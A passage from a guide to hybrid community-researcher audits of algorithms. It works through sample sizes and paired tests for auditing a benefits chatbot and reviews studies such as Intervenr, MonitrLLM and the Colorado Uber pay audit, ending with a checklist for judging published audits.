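Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* explains where the 16 comes from. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a result to be significant 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², and 2 × 2.8² is 15.68, or roughly 16.

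For the chatbot, p is 0.115 and d is 0.03, so the team needs about 1,800 usable answers per group. In the Instacart audit, researchers could use only 44% of submissions. At that rate, the volunteers would need to collect about 4,100 answers per group, or 8,200 in all. Raising the usable share to 80% would cut the total to about 4,500, so better instructions may help more than better recruitment.

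These figures are rough. If second-language speakers actually get wrong answers 12% of the time, the team needs about 3,900 usable answers per group instead of 1,800. Columbia University advises treating such calculations as a guide rather than a requirement.

Testing several types of complaint requires an even larger sample. With five types, the team would have to test each at the 1% level to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. By Lehr's figures, the 16 then becomes 23.5, and the same comparison needs about 2,700 usable answers per group. It makes more sense for the association to decide which problem matters most and for the researchers to test that one properly.

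The problems described in the other 350 reports then remain unmeasured, and users may not have reported every problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* points out that users learn to look for certain kinds of error and miss others, so researchers should include some kinds of cases that never appeared on the form.

### Lowering the number with paired tests

Some benefit questions are so hard that the chatbot will get them wrong however they are worded. In the design above, one group may happen to ask more of these than the other, so the sample has to be large enough to make up for chance differences. A paired test removes this problem by having each volunteer ask the same question twice, first in their own words and then, in a new chat, by pasting in a standard English version written by the team. Half the volunteers do it in the opposite order.

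Suppose 100 pairs typically turn out like this:

| | Standard version right | Standard version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's version right | 85 | 2 |
| Volunteer's version wrong | 5 | 8 |

The error rates are still 13% and 10%, but the chatbot treats the two versions differently in only 7 pairs. Lehr's rule also works for pairs if p(1 − p) is replaced by half the variance of the difference within a pair. That variance is the share of pairs with different results minus d², which here is 0.07 − 0.0009. The rule then gives a sample size of about 614 pairs, or roughly 1,200 answers instead of 3,600.

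In *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, Düvel and Kopiez (2022) compare several formulas for tests of this kind. One, adapted to detect a difference in either direction, gives about 575 pairs. Düvel and Kopiez recommend planning for the higher figure when the formulas disagree.

The saving depends on the chatbot tending to fail on both versions in a pair. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both wrong in only 1.3% of pairs, and the results would differ in about 20%. The team would then need about 1,800 pairs and would have saved nothing. Without earlier data, nobody can know how often the results will differ, so a pilot with about 100 pairs is worthwhile.

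Unusable records can also erase much of the saving from pairing, since a pair counts only if both screenshots are good. If mistakes spoil whole pairs and 44% of pairs are usable, the volunteers have to collect about 1,400 pairs. If mistakes affect each screenshot independently, only 19% of pairs are usable (0.44²), and the volunteers need nearly 3,200 pairs, or about 6,300 screenshots. That is not much better than the 8,200 needed without pairing. Checking both screenshots before the volunteer leaves the session avoids most of this loss.

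The number of people who supply the pairs also matters, because results from the same person tend to be correlated. Düvel and Kopiez divide the number of pairs by a correction factor, which lies between 1 and the number of pairs each person contributes. If 100 volunteers send ten pairs each and the factor is 2, their 1,000 pairs count as only 500.

A paired test isolates the effect of wording, so it supports a narrower claim. If second-language speakers more often ask about difficult subjects, such as residence permits, they may get worse advice overall than the test suggests. The association may care more about this overall difference than about the effect of wording. It should decide which comparison it wants before accepting the cheaper test.

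### Volunteers follow the researchers' protocol

In the Instacart audit, volunteers filled identical baskets while researchers gave instructions on a video call. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) took more control by changing what participants saw. Most audits record what a system shows people but not how those people would respond to a different system. The team built a browser tool, Intervenr, to study both.

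In the first week, Intervenr recorded the advertisements that participants saw on the web. In the second week, it replaced each person's advertisements with ones shown to a randomly chosen partner. This removed the targeting but kept the advertisements realistic, since companies had aimed them at someone else.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific. Of the 5,600 people who answered a short screening survey, 1,310 signed up. The researchers offered places to 600 of them, of whom 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished. Each person who finished earned $30. The tool collected over 500,000 advertisements.

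Participants rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 out of 7, slightly below neutral. After the swap, they rated the advertisements they had seen that week at 2.74, so targeting made a difference. But they also seemed to get used to the unfamiliar ones. After a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, they rated their interest in them about 17% higher than before the swap. Lam and colleagues suggest that repetition accounts for some of targeted advertising's success.

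The evidence for the drop is stronger than the evidence for the rise. Every participant swapped in the same week, so there was no comparison group to show how the ratings would have changed without the swap. The study's overall statistical model, which pooled people's own and their partners' advertisements, showed no significant change in interest between the two weeks. Intervenr could not change advertisements on phones, so participants still saw their own targeted advertisements there, and a complete swap might have had different effects. The tool is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, the team already expected that new rules for Chrome extensions might restrict it.

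Participants had very little control over the study. They could review their records and delete any they did not want to share, and a quarter did, but they did not choose the research question or the change to their advertisements. Lam and colleagues recommend giving users a more active role in future.

Organisers can combine community and researcher control without losing much rigour. In the Instacart audit, for example, the volunteers on each call could have nominated two products for everyone to add to the basket, and the prices would still have been comparable because everyone would have checked the same items. The researchers would only have needed to report these products separately, since volunteers might have nominated ones whose prices already looked suspicious.

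### A panel runs beside an open reporting channel

An auditor can use a panel like Citizen Browser's to estimate how common a problem is, and an open form to find problems that nobody expected. Each also helps the auditor interpret the other. Suppose an audit has a panel of 1,000 randomly chosen users and a form open to everyone. In one month, the form receives 300 reports of a billing error and 300 of a privacy leak. In the panel, 20 people encounter the billing error and none encounter the leak. The billing error therefore affects about 2% of users, while the leak, by the 3/n rule, probably affects fewer than 0.3%, a difference the auditor could not have seen from the form alone.

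The leak may still be the more serious problem, and the panel would have missed it. Once people report it, the organisers can design a test for it or ask the panel about it directly.

*MonitrLLM* proposes a cheaper version in which the same people supply both kinds of data, using a browser extension for auditing chatbots. After a conversation, the user fills in a short form about what happened, what they wanted and how it went, gives a rating from 1 to 5, and pastes in a link. The software uses the link to fetch the full conversation, so auditors can study problems that develop over several messages. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with personalised tools.

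In a two-week pilot, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States used ChatGPT as they normally would and reported conversations they thought worth reflecting on. They sent 206 reports, but the researchers could not analyse 12 of them because the links no longer worked.

Students rated the conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average. But when two researchers read each conversation alongside the student's notes, they found that 45 of the 194 (23%) had not met the student's goal. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave the conversation a 4, and noted that about 10% of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate. Someone with only the rating or the transcript would probably have counted that conversation as a success.

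Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. The researchers' interpretation is that people often ask again because the first answer was poor, so the follow-ups may not have caused the failures. Task difficulty may also explain part of the gap, since coding had the highest share of conversations with follow-ups and one of the highest failure rates.

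The pilot was too small to support some of its comparisons. The researchers describe failures as concentrated in academic work, where 30% of conversations failed, compared with 22% of everyday ones. By Lehr's rule, an 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 440 conversations of each kind, and the pilot had 100 academic and 60 everyday conversations. The researchers do call these comparisons descriptive, though, and present the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the tool.

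The 23% failure rate also covers only conversations that students chose to report. The researchers suggest adding a mode that automatically captures a random share of conversations. If only 12% of those had failed, an auditor would know that letting students choose what to report had roughly doubled the rate. The volunteered reports would still be useful for finding new kinds of failure.

The random mode would not correct for who installs the extension. Users would also have to say what they had wanted from each randomly chosen conversation, and self-selection would return if some ignored the request. The extension would capture some conversations that users had not meant to share, so they would need a chance to delete these before anyone read them.

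The researchers describe the tool as community-centred, but they wrote the form and the categories of failure themselves. They acknowledge this and recommend that communities help design the form in future. They have published the code, so a group can change the questions or adapt the tool to another chatbot, but somebody in the group has to run a server.

### Researchers work inside a community organisation

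Researchers who spend time in an organisation learn things that a formal consultation might miss. Binns and colleagues spent time at Worker Info Exchange for the Uber audit. In Colorado, Calacci and colleagues had planned to ask passengers what they paid, until drivers explained that they could lose their jobs over it.

The Colorado team also included a part-time union organiser and a part-time Uber driver, which helped with checking the data. One team member requested rides from another, and the records from Argyle, the commercial data service, matched what the driver and passenger had seen on their phones. A few rides cannot rule out rare errors, but most outside teams could not have run this check so easily.

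Sharing control with a community makes researchers less independent. Calacci and colleagues say their sympathy for the workers probably affected how they collected and analysed the data. When they interviewed two union officers about the tool, the officers barely criticised it, perhaps because they hoped to keep working with the team. An outside interviewer might have heard more complaints.

This approach also spreads slowly because it depends on personal trust. The project began when a researcher contacted an organisation they knew well. Three other unions later became interested in the tool, but they wanted pay data in general rather than for a particular law or campaign. A research team can work closely with only a few groups, even if it can supply software to many at once.

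### How hybrid audits fail

Researchers may drop questions they cannot measure. In Colorado, the team set aside the drivers' question about bonus offers because the evidence was too dangerous to collect. The decision was sensible, but someone who read only the published figures might assume that offers had never been a problem. The union did not forget the issue, and the law passed in 2024 gives drivers more information about offers and more time to consider them, although the researchers never measured either.

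The remedy is to keep a list of every question the community raises, record why any were dropped, and publish the list with the results. The partners can also agree at the start to use interviews or case studies for one question if they cannot answer it with numbers.

A community can also lose control of publication. In Colorado, only the research team holds the key that opens every driver's records. This protects drivers' privacy, but it means the union sees the data mainly through slides the researchers prepare. If the union could veto results instead, readers would have little reason to trust the ones it released, because a union campaigning against Uber might prefer to leave some out. For example, the records show Uber's average share falling from about 44% at its peak in 2021–2022 to about 24% in 2024.

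A written agreement, signed before anyone collects data, can deal with both dangers. It should settle:

- which questions the audit will answer, and who can change them
- who owns the records, who can open them, and when the team will delete them
- how long the community has to review the results before release, for example 14 days
- what the community can demand in that time, such as correcting errors, removing details that identify someone, and adding a reply
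- that neither side can block a finding because it is unwelcome

The people who supply the data should have a say in these terms. *Gig2Gether* (2025) cites earlier research in which drivers discussed how to govern a shared pool of their data and who should have access to it.

Organisers can also ask researchers for documents from previous partnerships. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 AI projects, including only those with a documented way for the people involved to influence decisions, not just supply data. Evidence of this influence included consent and redaction policies, licensing terms and data access committees. Such documents do not prove that a partnership was fair, but a team that has worked with several communities and cannot produce any has probably kept control for itself.

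The analysis may also take so long that people have stopped paying attention by the time it appears. If volunteers ask the benefits chatbot 200 questions a week, they need 41 weeks to collect 8,200 answers. The paired version needs only 2,800 answers, which take 14 weeks to collect. The city may change the chatbot in the meantime. Chen and colleagues complain that long audits often produce outdated results, and *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) lists short-lived validity among the weaknesses of current audits.

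The Colorado project managed its timing well. It started in June 2023, and the union had a first report that October, before the 2024 legislative session. The research paper came out in 2025, after the law had passed. Other teams can agree on two release dates, one for a short report in time for a vote or hearing and a later one for the full analysis. Researchers can write the analysis code and test it on invented records while volunteers are still collecting data.

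Some of the Colorado project's early figures later changed, so a first report should contain only simple results, labelled as provisional. The team should also decide in advance how much data it will use. If researchers test the results every week and publish as soon as a difference looks significant, their chance of reporting a difference that does not exist will be far above 5%.

### A checklist for judging a published audit

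These questions apply to any audit, whoever ran it. A bad answer to one of them seldom makes the whole audit worthless.

1. Does the audit claim that something happens, how often it happens, what causes it, or who is responsible? Is its evidence of the right kind for that claim?
2. Who chose the question and the test cases, and had they already seen any results?
3. Did the auditors test their main hypothesis on fresh cases, or on the same ones that suggested it?
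4. Who took part, and who refused or dropped out? How different would the missing people have to be to change the conclusion?
5. How many records did the auditors discard, and why? Did anyone check the ones they kept?
6. If people judged what was harmful, who were they? Did those most affected disagree with the rest?
7. How large is the effect, and how wide is the margin of error? If the auditors found nothing, did they have enough cases to detect a difference that matters?
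8. When did they collect the data, has the system changed since, and could someone else repeat the test?
9. Who paid for the audit, and who could have stopped its publication? Does it report anything that its own side would have preferred to leave out?
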